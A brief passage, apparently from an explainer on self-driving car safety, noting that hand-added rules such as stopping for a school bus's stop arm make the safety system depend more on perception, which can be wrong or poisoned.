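Engineers can add a rule for the school bus, such as staying stopped while the stop arm is out, but the safety system would then have to recognise school buses. The more such rules it applies, the more it depends on perception, which can also be wrong or poisoned.
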